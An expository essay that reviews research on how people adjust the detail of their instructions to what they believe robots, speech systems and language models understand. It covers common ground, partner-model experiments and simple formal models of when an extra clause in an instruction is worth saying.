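# How people fit the detail of their instructions to what they think a machine can understand

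## What counts as detail in an instruction

Anyone who gives an instruction has to decide how much to spell out. This depends partly on the task and partly on the listener, which here means the person, robot, computer program or language model (such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that must carry out the instruction. Instructors cannot directly observe what a listener can understand, so they rely on what they believe about it, and they may badly overestimate or underestimate what a machine can understand.

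Take a request to clear a desk for a visitor. On the desk are a blue mug (the only mug in the room), a stack of papers, and a laptop halfway through a backup that will fail if anyone closes the lid. To a colleague, the instructor might say:

> Could you clear my desk for the visitor?

A simple robot that accepts only movement commands needs something more like this, and then as much again for the papers:

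> Move to the desk. Grip the mug. Lift it. Move to the sink. Lower it. Release.

Suppose instead that the robot runs on an agent, a language model that plans its own actions. The same person might type:

> Clear my desk so that it looks tidy for a visitor. Put the blue mug in the sink and the papers on the shelf. Keep the papers in order, throw nothing away, and ask me if you are unsure where something goes.

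The colleague's instruction contains only a goal, while the simple robot's lists every movement but leaves out the goal. The agent's contains a goal, places for two objects, two prohibitions and a standing order to ask. None of the three mentions the backup.

### What the listener already shares

Eight words are enough for the colleague because of what the two people know they share. Psychologists call this common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Knowledge is mutual only if each person knows that the other has it. If the colleague overheard a phone call about the backup, the instructor can't rely on her knowing about it unless he knows she heard the call.

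Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, trace common ground to three sources, all present in the desk example. Both people belong to the same office, where everybody knows that dirty mugs go in the sink. Both can see the desk. And the instructor told the colleague about the backup in conversation that morning. The agent shares less with the instructor. Its training text covers offices in general, but it needs a camera to see this desk, and it has nothing from the morning's conversation unless someone typed it in. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who lacks context on the user's norms and workflows.

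Audience design means shaping what one says to suit a particular listener. In Clark and Murphy's account, the listener also assumes that the speaker has done this and interprets the words accordingly. If a friend points toward two men, one of them in a Napoleon costume, and says "look at that man," the listener picks the one in costume, because a friend who thought those words were enough must have meant the man who stands out.

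People don't always fit their instructions to what they think a machine can understand. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) treats audience design as the commonly accepted main driver of how people speak to machines, but adds that users may also speak egocentrically, or from their own point of view. Instructions given this way have predictable gaps. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) says that our omissions "are not random" and that we often leave out what seems obvious to us.

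*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Grice (1975), gives the standard answer to how much an instructor should say. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where a helper should hand over four screws if the job needs four, rather than two or six. He stated his maxims for the exchange of information, but noted that they would need to be broadened to cover directing the actions of others.

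Grice had doubts about the "no more" half. Extra information might only waste time, or it might confuse hearers by raising side issues or by making them look for a point in it. Clark and Murphy illustrate the search for a point with "sit in the desk chair," which sounds odd in a room with one chair because "desk" implies a contrast with other chairs. "The blue mug" could likewise make a listener look for a mug of another color.

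To follow the maxim, an instructor has to estimate what the listener needs. The instructor bases this estimate on a partner model, a set of beliefs about what the listener knows, understands and can do. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as beliefs about a dialogue partner's communicative ability that start from experience and stereotype and change during the dialogue. In the questionnaire, users of speech interfaces rate a machine between pairs of opposites. "Competent–incompetent" and "interpretive–literal" belong to different subscales, so a person can rate a machine as both highly competent and highly literal.

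That difference reflects two abilities, comprehension, which is correctly understanding what the instructor says, and gap-filling, which is doing the right thing about what the instructor leaves out. A literal listener comprehends the instruction but fills few gaps or none. The simple robot may execute "grip the mug, lift it" flawlessly, but it will do so even if the mug is full of coffee.

### Four things that go by the name of detail

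Researchers may measure the detail in an instruction by its word count, its redundant modifiers, the size of its steps, or its explicit constraints and checks. These measures don't necessarily increase together.

Words are the easiest to count and tell us the least. Here is a fourth way of asking for a clear desk:

> Please do a really thorough, careful and professional job of clearing my desk, paying close attention to everything on it, so that it ends up looking as clean, organized and welcoming as it possibly can.

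This instruction is more than four times as long as the request to the colleague, and the listener still doesn't know where the papers go. In a similar but real example, Anthropic's guide recommends expanding "Create an analytics dashboard" into a 22-word version that asks for as many relevant features as possible and for work beyond the basics. The longer version may well produce a better dashboard, since it tells the model how much to attempt, but it doesn't name a single feature or step.

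A modifier, or describing word, is redundant if the listener can pick out the right object without it. Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, use the example of "the green apple" when only one apple is in view. Redundancy depends on the scene as well as the phrase, so "green" would stop being redundant if someone added a red apple.

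Granularity is the size of the steps in an instruction, which can range from a bare goal to single movements. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this range with a forklift operator, who can act on "grab a pallet" and on the finer, longer command "tilt back a little bit."

Granularity is hard to put a number on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, consider counts of words, of objects and of action verbs, and set beside them a measure called width, which they take from research on automated planning. The width of an instruction is the largest number of facts the listener must keep track of at the same moment on the best route from the starting state to the requested one. Their worked example is cleaning shoes with a wet rag:

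- Walking to the rag has a width of 1, since only the distance to the rag matters.
- Soaking the rag has a width of 3: the robot must be holding it, standing at the sink, and have the tap running.
- Cleaning both of two shoes has a width of 4, because on the way to the second shoe the robot must keep hold of the rag, keep it wet, leave the first shoe clean and close the remaining distance.

For *k* shoes the width is *k* + 2. When an instruction consists of several rules, its width is that of the widest rule, so cutting a job into smaller rules brings the width down. By the same logic "clear my desk" grows wider with every object on the desk, while its word count stays at three. In the set of instructions that Huang and colleagues built, the finest-grained average about 41 words each and the second-coarsest about 42. (The robot receives them one at a time as it works, so a fine-grained version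 of a whole job still takes more words in total.)

Constraints ("throw nothing away") specify what must stay true, and checks ("ask me if you are unsure") specify when to stop and report, but neither specifies how to do the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* quotes two examples that add no steps, both from the advice that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its users. One is "Keep the approved dates and budget figures unchanged," and the other tells the model to draft a message without sending it.

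The four ways of asking for a clear desk come out like this:

| Instruction | Words | Redundant modifiers | Granularity | Constraints and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the colleague | 8 | 0 | Goal only | 0 |
| To the simple robot (mug only) | 16 | 0 | Single movements | 0 |
| To the agent | 42 | 1 | Goal, plus places for two objects | 3 |
| "Really thorough, careful and professional" | 35 | 0 | Goal only | 0 |

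The finest-grained instruction has fewer than half as many words as the vaguest one. "Grip the mug. Lift it" has only five words, but it is finer-grained than any instruction the agent gets.

A single edit can also move two of the measures in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and leaving the model room to choose a path, rather than writing process-heavy prompts. Someone who follows that advice and also the advice about a hard rule or two ends up with a coarser but more constrained instruction, so asking whether it is "more detailed" isn't useful. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "compass" for an instruction that gives the destination and leaves the route open. Its "railway tracks" include prescribed steps, required check-ins and rules about the output, so the term combines measures that can vary independently.

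The four measures of detail don't capture reasons very well. Anthropic suggests explaining a ban on ellipses by saying that software will read the text aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. The explanation adds no constraints or steps, so only the word count changes, but it gives the model a reason to avoid other unpronounceable symbols that the instruction doesn't list.

### Too much or too little, compared with what

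Over-specification can mean saying more than the task needs, or saying more than the same instructor would say to a person. Under-specification can likewise mean saying less than either. People easily confuse the two senses, but the desk example shows that an instruction can be over-specified in one and under-specified in the other. The agent's instruction is five times as long as the colleague's, so it is over-specified compared with what a person would be told. It is still under-specified for the task, because an agent that tidies by closing the laptop will ruin the backup. The order to ask when unsure doesn't help, since nothing about an open laptop would make the agent unsure.

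An instruction can also be short but complete. "Lamp off" is shorter and blunter than anything most people would say to a colleague, but it contains all the detail required to turn off a voice-controlled lamp.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. It gives the example of a travel-advice program whose prompt covers tone and budget but not visas. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps in researchers' first requests to AI research tools into scope (which years, places or populations), precise terminology, and preferences about the answer.

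Some authors use "underspecified" more strictly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates an ambiguous request, which has more than one possible meaning, from an underspecified one, which states the problem clearly but leaves out information needed to solve it. "Clear my desk" is ambiguous if it could mean either neat piles or a bare surface. The missing backup is underspecification in the strict sense, which is harder to notice than ambiguity because nothing in the wording suggests that something has been left out. Both kinds of request say too little for the task.

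The task baseline depends on the listener. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its programming tool, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The programming work had not become simpler. "What the task needs" therefore means what a particular listener needs to do the task acceptably, or to a standard "sufficient for current purposes," in Clark and Brennan's phrase.

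The human baseline depends on which person is chosen. Anthropic advises users to try a prompt on a colleague with minimal context, and to expect the model to be confused wherever the colleague is. That is a sensible test, but a colleague who heard about the backup this morning would understand the eight-word request without difficulty. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimize their combined work, so a speaker will often say something incomplete and let the partner's questions finish it. The eight words may therefore be only the start of a longer exchange, in which case comparing them with a complete written brief for a machine will understate how much people tell each other.

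### Two common claims

One claim, based on the partner model, is that people say too much to machines they think are literal. Doyle and colleagues describe a view in the research literature that users treat speech interfaces as "at-risk" listeners, with whom communication is likely to fail. According to Dunn and Cai, one consequence is that a speaker might add redundant words to help a computer that seems weak at language find the right object.

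People who doubt a machine's abilities may give it more of some kinds of detail but not others. If they doubt that it can fill gaps, they have reason to add steps and constraints. If they doubt that it can understand them, they may instead keep the wording short and simple, and Doyle and colleagues also report this view among users. Instructions could therefore contain more constraints without containing more words or modifiers. They could also contain more detail than a person would be given but no more than the task requires, if a literal machine needs everything people tell it.

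The other claim is that people say too little to language models that seem capable. According to Yang and colleagues, developers assume they don't need to state everything in a prompt, because the model should ideally fill in the gaps with common sense, as a human would. On this account, people leave details out because they overestimate what the model can understand.

These omissions might also have another cause. Wen and colleagues point out that people who turn to a research tool often lack a clear picture of what they need, or the vocabulary to express it, and such people would give a human librarian a request with just as little detail. The instructor who doesn't mention the backup because it seems obvious might not mention it to a temp either. We can attribute an omission to a model's apparent competence only if we show that the same person would have told more to a human or to a machine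 that seemed less capable.

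## How people judge what a machine can understand

People form an opinion of a machine before they have seen it do anything. Someone meeting the desk-clearing robot for the first time knows only that it is a robot, how old it looks and perhaps what it sounds like. They have to decide from that whether to say "clear my desk" or list the movements.

The psychologist Herbert Clark proposed that people estimate what strangers know from the communities those strangers seem to belong to. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an Edinburgh native, who can name the Scott Monument to another native but might describe its height and shape to a visitor. A machine's "community" is other computers or robots, so the speaker starts from whatever they believe about those in general. Doyle and colleagues call this starting point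 a global partner model. The speaker may later build a local partner model, which is specific to one partner.

### A label and a start-up screen

People talk differently when they believe their partner is a computer. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues showed this in five experiments with a picture game (*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, 2011). Participants alternated between choosing the picture that matched a partner's description and naming a picture for the partner. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer. A script supplied all of the partner's responses, so any difference in what participants said had to come from what they believed.

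The experiments measured word matching (lexical alignment), the reuse of a partner's words. Suppose a picture shows a bench, and the partner has called it a "seat." When the picture appears again, the participant can say "bench," as most people would, or copy the partner. Participants tended to copy both kinds of partner, in typing and in speech. They copied "computers" more than "people," and copied computers that seemed less capable more than those that seemed more capable. Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) report in *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* that participants copied even names that people choose less than 20% of the time on their own, and did so eight turns after the partner had used them.

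The 2010 review describes an earlier experiment by the same group. Participants twice named an object in their own way, such as "bench," and both times saw on screen that their partner had picked the right picture. The partner then used an unusual name for it. Although participants had seen that the partner understood their own word, the next time they named the object they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought they were playing with a computer, and 15% of the time if they thought it was a person.

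People treat some human partners in a similar way. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues, in *Lexical alignment to non-native speakers*, found that native speakers of British English copied a non-native partner's words more than a native partner's, but only when they had no evidence of how well the partner was doing at the game. The people who thought they were playing with a computer had such evidence and kept copying.

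People might copy a partner's word for at least three reasons, which Branigan and colleagues weigh in their 2010 review. First, hearing a word makes it easier to produce, but this should work equally well whoever said it. Second, people copy each other to be polite or friendly, which gives them no reason to copy a computer more than a person. The third reason is audience design, which means choosing words the partner is likely to understand. A partner that has just said "seat" presumably understands the word, and this matters more to a speaker who doubts the partner's vocabulary. Audience design seems a sound explanation for why people copy computers more than they copy other people, but the other two reasons may still explain much of the copying that happens with any partner.

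In 2006, Pearson and colleagues dropped the human partner. All participants knew they were playing with a computer, and as it appeared to start up, they saw one of two screens. One was labeled "Basic version," carried a 1987 copyright date and quoted an invented magazine review that described the program as limited but good value. The other was labeled "Advanced version: Professional edition," carried the current year and quoted a review that praised expensive, sophisticated technology. The program then behaved identically for everyone and made no errors. Participants still rated the "advanced" computer as more competent, and they matched the "basic" computer's word choices more often.

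These experiments measured which words people chose, and "seat" is no more detailed than "bench." They show that people hold different beliefs about different partners and act on those beliefs, but not whether people give more detail to a machine. The game also gives participants a word to copy, which someone writing a first instruction to a new robot doesn't have.

Some older studies measured how much people say to computers, with mixed results. Cowan and colleagues describe telephone conversations about air fares and timetables in which callers who believed they were talking to a computer used more words but gave less information than callers who believed they were talking to a person. (The "really thorough, careful and professional" request for a clear desk also used more words to give less information.) Another study in their review found that people used shorter utterances with computers.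 The 2010 review describes an experiment with typed questions in which people first wrote shorter messages to a supposed computer than to a supposed person, but the difference had disappeared by the second half of the conversation.

### Where the partner makes no difference

A machine's voice also affects how capable it seems. Cowan and colleagues played descriptions of eight objects to 63 people, using a monotone robotic voice, a more humanlike synthetic voice, or recordings of the researchers themselves. They told everyone the voice was computer-generated. Listeners then rated, on seven-point scales, a computer that would use such a voice. On the scale from incompetent to competent, the robotic voice scored 3.7, the humanlike one 4.8 and the recordings 5.3. On the scale from inflexible to flexible, the scores were 2.2, 3.5 and 4.1.

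The researchers then had other people play a spoken version of the picture game with a human partner, a robotic voice or a humanlike voice, and this time measured whether they copied their partner's grammar. Someone who has just heard "the chef handing the jug to the waitress" can use the same structure for the next picture or switch to the form "handing the waitress the jug." Participants used the "to the waitress" form more often after hearing it than after hearing the alternative, by 12 percentage points with the human partner, 15 with the robotic voice and 20 with the humanlike voice. The differences between partners were not statistically significant. If people copied grammar to help a weak partner, the increase should have been largest with the robotic voice. But with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

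In a second experiment, 57 people described colored shapes, choosing between "the red square" and the much rarer "the square that's red." Again, the partner made no significant difference. But participants used the rare form in only 88 of 4,104 descriptions, which left little room for a difference to appear.

People may adapt only the choices they notice, which would reconcile these results with the work on words. The 2010 review describes a typed game in which people copied a computer's grammar more than a person's, but only when the next picture required the verb their partner had just used. Repeating the verb probably made the two structures easier to compare. In Cowan and colleagues' first experiment, the verb always changed. If noticing matters, people should adapt the amount of detail more as they adapt words than as they adapt grammar, since an instructor can hardly fail to notice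 the difference between stating a goal and listing every movement. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

The results for words may also be out of date. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analyzed logs of real conversations with ChatGPT to see how far users and the model adapt to each other's language. It scored one type of word at a time, such as negations. The score for negations is the share of a user's replies to model turns containing a negation that also contain one, minus the share of all the user's replies that contain one. If the shares are 38% and 30%, the score is 0.08. A score of zero means the model's wording made no difference.

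| Conversation (English) | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| Everyday conversation between people | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| Technical support chat between people | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

Function words are small grammatical words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. On both measures, people adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other. Blevins suggests that fluency is the reason, and that once a machine's language is coherent enough, people fall into the habits they have with other people.

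That is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to establish it. The comparison covers different people talking about different things, and two parties may repeat a noun because they are discussing the same subject. ChatGPT's users had also been reading its answers, so they were no longer relying on a label alone. The logs also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models have long since surpassed. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the gap between 67% and 15% would reappear if someone repeated the bench experiment with a language model.

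### Hearing, thinking and knowing

So far "capable" has covered both comprehension and gap-filling, but people may think a machine has one without the other. One experiment compared how first-time robot users spoke to a robot and to a human partner. They spoke to the robot more loudly, at a higher pitch and with exaggerated clarity, as if they doubted that it would recognize their words. Yet they often assumed, in what they said, that it could think like a person. The researchers concluded that these users worried about fragile speech recognition but believed the robot was extremely good at processing information.

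In the office, this would be someone who says "CLEAR. MY. DESK." and stops there. They put all their effort into comprehension rather than gap-filling, so the robot recognizes every word but still lacks the information it needs to put the papers away. Shouting doesn't mean that this person thinks the robot is stupid, or that they will spell out the steps. The evidence is limited because loud, clear speech addresses only the first stage of comprehension, getting the words right, and because the researchers inferred both beliefs from how people talked.

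Studies of spatial directions also show that people make assumptions about what a listener can fill in. "The mug on the left," for example, leaves the listener to work out whose left the speaker means. *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) reviews several studies in which people directed robots. In a 2006 study, people gave directions almost entirely from the robot's point of view, and some stood up to line themselves up with it. In a 2001 study, people often described a path ("drive 1 meter ahead") when they could have named the goal ("drive up to the right cube"). People in these studies seem to have doubted that the robot could work out a viewpoint or a route, so they did it themselves, which made their instructions more detailed in the 2001 study.

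In a 2005 study, people speaking to a silent robot nearly always took its point of view, while people speaking to a robot that could produce speech used their own more often, along with more complex sentences. These speakers apparently took the robot's speech as a sign that it could also work out which side was someone else's left, which is a separate skill. People who use a fluent language model could make the same mistake, though a study of earlier robots can't show how often they do.

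Doubts about a machine can shorten an instruction as well as lengthen it. In a 2014 experiment that Loy and Demberg also describe, people told either a human or a robot character where to find an object in a virtual building. They used fewer words with the robot and mentioned more fixed locations, such as a table by the bed. They gave the human character more step-by-step directions. The researchers thought people had assumed that a robot would do better with streamlined instructions.

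People also make assumptions about what a machine knows, apart from how well it hears or reasons. Doyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used more American vocabulary with a speech system presented as American than with one presented as Irish. People used the system's accent to judge what it would know, as they used a person's hometown in the Scott Monument example.

### When the machine gives the instructions

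Loy and Demberg also ran three experiments of their own, in which participants followed spoken instructions instead of giving them. The instructions came from a partner that was supposedly a person or a computer. Each participant saw a table from above, with figures representing themselves and the partner. The partner would ask for "the stapler on the right" when there were two identical staplers. If the partner sat on the opposite side, the participant had to decide whether "right" meant their own right or the partner's.

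The researchers classed participants by the viewpoint they used on most of these trials:

| Experiment | Ambiguous words | Partner | Mostly used own viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, right | Person | 108 of 134 (81%) |
| 1 | Left, right | Computer | 125 of 140 (89%) |
| 2 | Front, back | Person | 8 of 99 (8%) |
| 2 | Front, back | Computer | 38 of 121 (31%) |
| 3 | Both | "Basic" computer | 53 of 138 (38%) |
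| 3 | Both | "Modern" computer | 88 of 146 (60%) |

By this count, the difference was borderline in the first experiment and clear in the other two. Loy and Demberg attribute the difference to the effort of taking another viewpoint, which people leave to a partner who seems capable of it. A participant who thinks the computer is sophisticated therefore expects "right" to mean the participant's right.

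The comparison between people and computers is harder to explain than the one between two computers. In a similar experiment in 2011, Duran and colleagues found the opposite: more participants took their partner's viewpoint when they believed the partner was a computer. Loy and Demberg, who collected their data in 2021 and 2022, speculate that people had come to expect more of computers by then. But higher expectations should only have narrowed the difference between computers and people. The result would reverse only if participants expected more of a computer than of another person, or cared less about sparing a computer effort. The first two experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

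The third experiment avoids the problem because both of the partners it compared were computers. They had different voices as well as different start-up windows, and participants found the modern one slightly easier to understand, so the effect may not come from apparent sophistication alone. The experiment is still good evidence that people leave more of the shared work to a machine that seems advanced. An instructor who thought the same way would leave more unsaid, but participants in this experiment never gave instructions.

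### Asking people what they believe

Most of this research infers people's beliefs about a machine from their behavior, which can become circular. If people talk differently to a machine, researchers conclude that their beliefs about it, called partner models, also differ, and then use those beliefs to explain why people talk differently. Doyle and colleagues developed the Partner Modelling Questionnaire so that researchers could measure the beliefs separately.

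The researchers first had 21 people ask questions of Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team, then suggest pairs of opposite words to describe how the three differed. They added pairs from existing questionnaires, cut the list to 51 and asked 390 people to use it to rate the speech interfaces they used most. They then checked which ratings rose and fell together and trimmed the list twice more, leaving 18 pairs in three groups. Nine pairs concern competence and dependability, six concern human-likeness, and three concern flexibility, including "interpretive–literal."

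In the 390-person study, the competence and flexibility groups had a correlation of only 0.11, so how competent somebody finds Alexa very weakly predicts how flexible they find it. This loosely fits the idea that people judge comprehension and gap-filling separately. The fit is loose because no word pair directly measures whether people think the machine will do the right thing about something the user leaves out, though "interpretive–literal" comes closest. Flexibility is also the group that the questionnaire measures least well. In a follow-up with 117 people, the flexibility items scored 0.54 for internal consistency, where 1 would mean that they all measured exactly the same thing, while the competence items scored 0.86.

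It isn't clear how well such ratings predict what people will say. Doyle and colleagues describe earlier findings on partner models and language as inconsistent, and the experiments that measured both also had mixed results. Pearson and colleagues found that ratings and word matching changed together. Cowan and colleagues found large differences in ratings of the voices but no detectable difference in grammar, although the people who rated the voices did not play the game.

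In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, 56 people completed the questionnaire before and after a game with a speech agent, which spoke fluently to some of them and hesitated with "uh" and "um" with the rest. The fluent agent's competence rating fell, even though participants got no feedback on the objects they themselves selected, while the hesitant agent's held steady. The researchers had expected hesitation to make the agent seem less competent. They suggest that it suited a game in which neither player could see everything. They also measured how much detail people gave the agent by recording whether they added the word "small" when a larger object of the same kind was in view. The estimated effect of fluency on this was so imprecise that it could have been large or zero.

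Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025) note in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* that there is little research on what users believe about dialogue systems built for practical tasks. The experiments with ratings compare groups, so they show at most that people, on average, rate a more impressive machine higher and treat it differently. Predicting how much detail a particular person will give would require evidence that people who rate a machine as more literal also give it more detail.

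## When an extra detail is worth giving

How much detail an instructor should give a machine depends on how literal they believe it is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much trouble it is to say more. The rule below shows how these considerations combine, though it is an illustration rather than a finding from the research literature.

Take one clause that the instructor could add to the request for a clear desk: "and leave the laptop open." Four numbers decide whether to add it:

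- *q* is the believed chance that the listener will take in the clause.
- *p* is the believed chance that the listener will act rightly without it.
- *L* is the loss if the listener acts wrongly and ruins the backup.
- *c* is the cost of saying the clause, in the same units as *L*.

Without the clause, the instructor expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The clause prevents that loss only if the listener takes it in, so the clause is worth saying when

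> *q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Here *q* stands for comprehension and *p* for gap-filling. Both are beliefs, so the instructor can apply the rule perfectly and still say too much or too little. With *L* = 10 and *c* = 1, three listeners come out like this:

| Listener | *q* | *p* | Value of the clause | Said? | Worth saying once *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude voice system | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No | 12.5 |
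| Literal listener | 0.95 | 0.2 | 7.6 | Yes | 1.3 |
| Colleague | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 | No | 21.1 |

The voice system and the colleague both get the short instruction. The voice system probably wouldn't understand the clause, and the colleague probably doesn't need it, having heard about the backup this morning. Because low comprehension and good gap-filling both produce short instructions, it is hard to infer the speaker's beliefs from a short instruction. If the laptop holds a month's work and *L* is 100, all three listeners get the clause.

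When a machine improves, whether people should say more or less to it depends on which ability got better. If the voice system's *q* doubles to 0.2, the clause is worth 1.6 and the instructor starts saying it. But if the literal listener's *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the clause's value falls from 7.6 to 0.95 and the instructor stops saying it.

### Whose wishes, and what else could go wrong

The value of *p* depends on the instructor as well as the listener, because a listener that guesses from what most people want will be right more often for someone with ordinary wishes. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this mathematically. Each user has a taste, such as how long an abstract should be, and users' tastes form a bell curve. The AI starts with this distribution but not the individual's taste, so a user who tells it nothing gets output suited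 to the average taste. Telling it more brings the output closer to the user's own taste but takes effort. The user can also do the job alone for a fixed amount of effort.

Users with common tastes accept the default and say nothing, those with rarer tastes say more, and those with the rarest work alone. With the settings used for the paper's plots, the silent group is everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or 61% of users. The model assumes that users understand the machine perfectly, so the silent users have decided that a slightly wrong abstract is good enough, rather than overestimated the machine. Users whose tastes are just common enough for them to accept the default end up furthest from what they wanted.

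The cost *c* of an extra detail can include losing the chance to say something else. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) models an AI that alerts a person during a time-critical task. If the AI says less about a problem the person can resolve, it has time to alert them to another that needs more explanation.

Some listeners can also ask questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a language model that can question the user before it responds, with a penalty for asking because users don't like answering. Suppose the literal listener asks in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise go wrong. If answering takes no effort, the clause is worth only 0.76 up front, and the instructor can wait for the question. But if answering takes as much effort as giving the clause, the clause is worth 1.44, and it's better to include it at the start.

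The rule also assumes that an extra clause never does harm. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that adding structure to a prompt can interfere with the reasoning of a sufficiently capable model. A small risk of this matters most when the listener would have got things right anyway. If the clause has a one-in-ten chance of misleading the colleague when she would otherwise have acted rightly, it does more harm than good, even if adding it takes no effort.

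### Capability as a single number

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe a machine's ability with one number instead of two. Their *θ* is the model's capacity to turn a prompt into a faithful result, *s* is the user's skill, *x* is the effort the user puts into the prompt and *k* is the cost of each unit of effort. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−*θsx*), which is zero with no effort and approaches 1 with ever smaller gains. The user wants the highest quality after subtracting *kx*, and the best effort is

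> *x*\* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

This holds when *θs* is greater than *k*. Otherwise even the first bit of effort costs more than it gains, and the user should make none. (That condition is the rule for the laptop clause with *p* = 0 and *L* = 1.)

Jahani and colleagues write that the best effort increases as capacity does. Differentiating their formula shows that this is only partly true. The slope is

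> d*x*\*/d*θ* = (1 − ln(*θs*/*k*)) / (*θ*²*s*)

which is positive only while *θs* is below e·*k*, or about 2.72 times the cost of effort. Above that point, the best effort falls. With *k* = 0.1 and *s* = 1:

| Capacity *θ* | Best effort *x*\* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 3.68 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The appendix to the paper proves that quality rises with capacity, but not that effort does. The factor 1 − ln(*θs*/*k*) appears there in the formula for how much users gain by changing their effort when the model improves. The appendix also assumes that *k* is close to zero, in which case effort falls over nearly the whole range of capacity. This doesn't affect the experiment in the same paper, in which people wrote longer prompts for the more capable image model. But if length is a fair measure of effort, the formula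 fits that result only when *k* is large enough for effort to rise with capacity.

Effort falls because a listener that understands well doesn't need telling twice, even though this machine fills no gaps and a user who makes no effort gets nothing. The same is true of the laptop clause if the instructor can repeat it and the listener has a fresh chance *q* of taking it in each time. With *p* = 0.2, a second mention to the literal listener is worth only 0.38, so one is enough. The instructor should say the clause three times to a listener with *q* = 0.3, since the first three mentions are worth 2.4, 1.68 and 1.18, and a fourth is worth only 0.82. The crude voice system still isn't worth telling once, so the instructor says the most to a listener that understands some of the time.

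### Speakers who imagine a listener

Researchers who study language use have a more general version of this trade-off, the Rational Speech Act model. Its speaker imagines a listener, estimates how likely that listener is to reach the intended meaning from each possible utterance, and weighs this against the cost of the utterance. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, write the usefulness of an utterance *u* for picking out an object *o* as

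> *U*(*u*, *o*) = *β*ᵢ ln *P*(*o* | *u*) − *β*꜀ *c*(*u*)

*P*(*o* | *u*) is the chance that the imagined listener picks the right object, *c*(*u*) is the effort the utterance takes, and the two *β*s set how much each matters. The speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to e^*U*, so the best one is the most likely but not certain.

The model's simplest imagined listener is the "literal listener," which *From partners to populations* (2021) defines as one that relies on the literal meaning of the words without reasoning about the speaker. The definition covers how a listener interprets what the speaker said, but not how it fills in what the speaker left out.

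Degen and colleagues use the model to explain redundant modifiers. Suppose there are three pins, one big and blue, one big and red, and one small and blue, and the speaker wants the small one. "Small" would be enough if words were either true or false of objects, but "small" is vague. Degen and colleagues give size words a reliability of 0.8 and color words 0.99, which makes "small blue" more likely than "small" to lead the listener to the right pin. They print the chances as 0.50 for "small blue" and 0.48 for "small", though their formula as stated gives 0.80 and 0.67. On either pair of figures the redundant word helps, and a speaker who cares enough about being understood will add it.

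In this example the doubt is about the words, and it would be the same for any listener. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, attach the doubt to a particular partner. They describe a partner model with three parts:

- Identity covers things like age and dialect, which affect what the partner is likely to mean and which words suit them, such as "apartment" for an American.
- Fidelity is how reliably the partner connects words with meanings, both in speaking and in understanding.
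- Knowledge is how closely the partner's messages keep to what a knowledgeable speaker would mean.

The speaker picks the utterance with the best combination of being likely to get the message across to this partner and being easy and appropriate to say. Earlier versions of the Rational Speech Act model already allowed for noise, so that a speaker would be more explicit in a loud room. Wu and Cai treat a partner's poor understanding as another source of noise. They also use the same three beliefs to explain how people interpret what the partner says. Someone who considers a partner unreliable should rely less on the partner's exact words when listening, and choose their own words more carefully when speaking.

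In this model, too, the amount of detail rises and then falls. Wu and Cai count descriptors, so "the cup" has one and "the red cup on the table" has three. As fidelity drops, each descriptor is less likely to get through, so the speaker adds more of them. Eventually, adding another helps too little to be worth the effort, and the speaker goes back to the shortest version. With the settings behind their plot, the best number is two for a perfectly reliable partner and five or six for one that gets only 2% or 3% of descriptors right. Below that, it drops to one. If each word took more effort, speakers could go back to the shortest version at a much higher fidelity. The curve is Wu and Cai's prediction, and testing it still requires an experiment that varies fidelity over a wide enough range.

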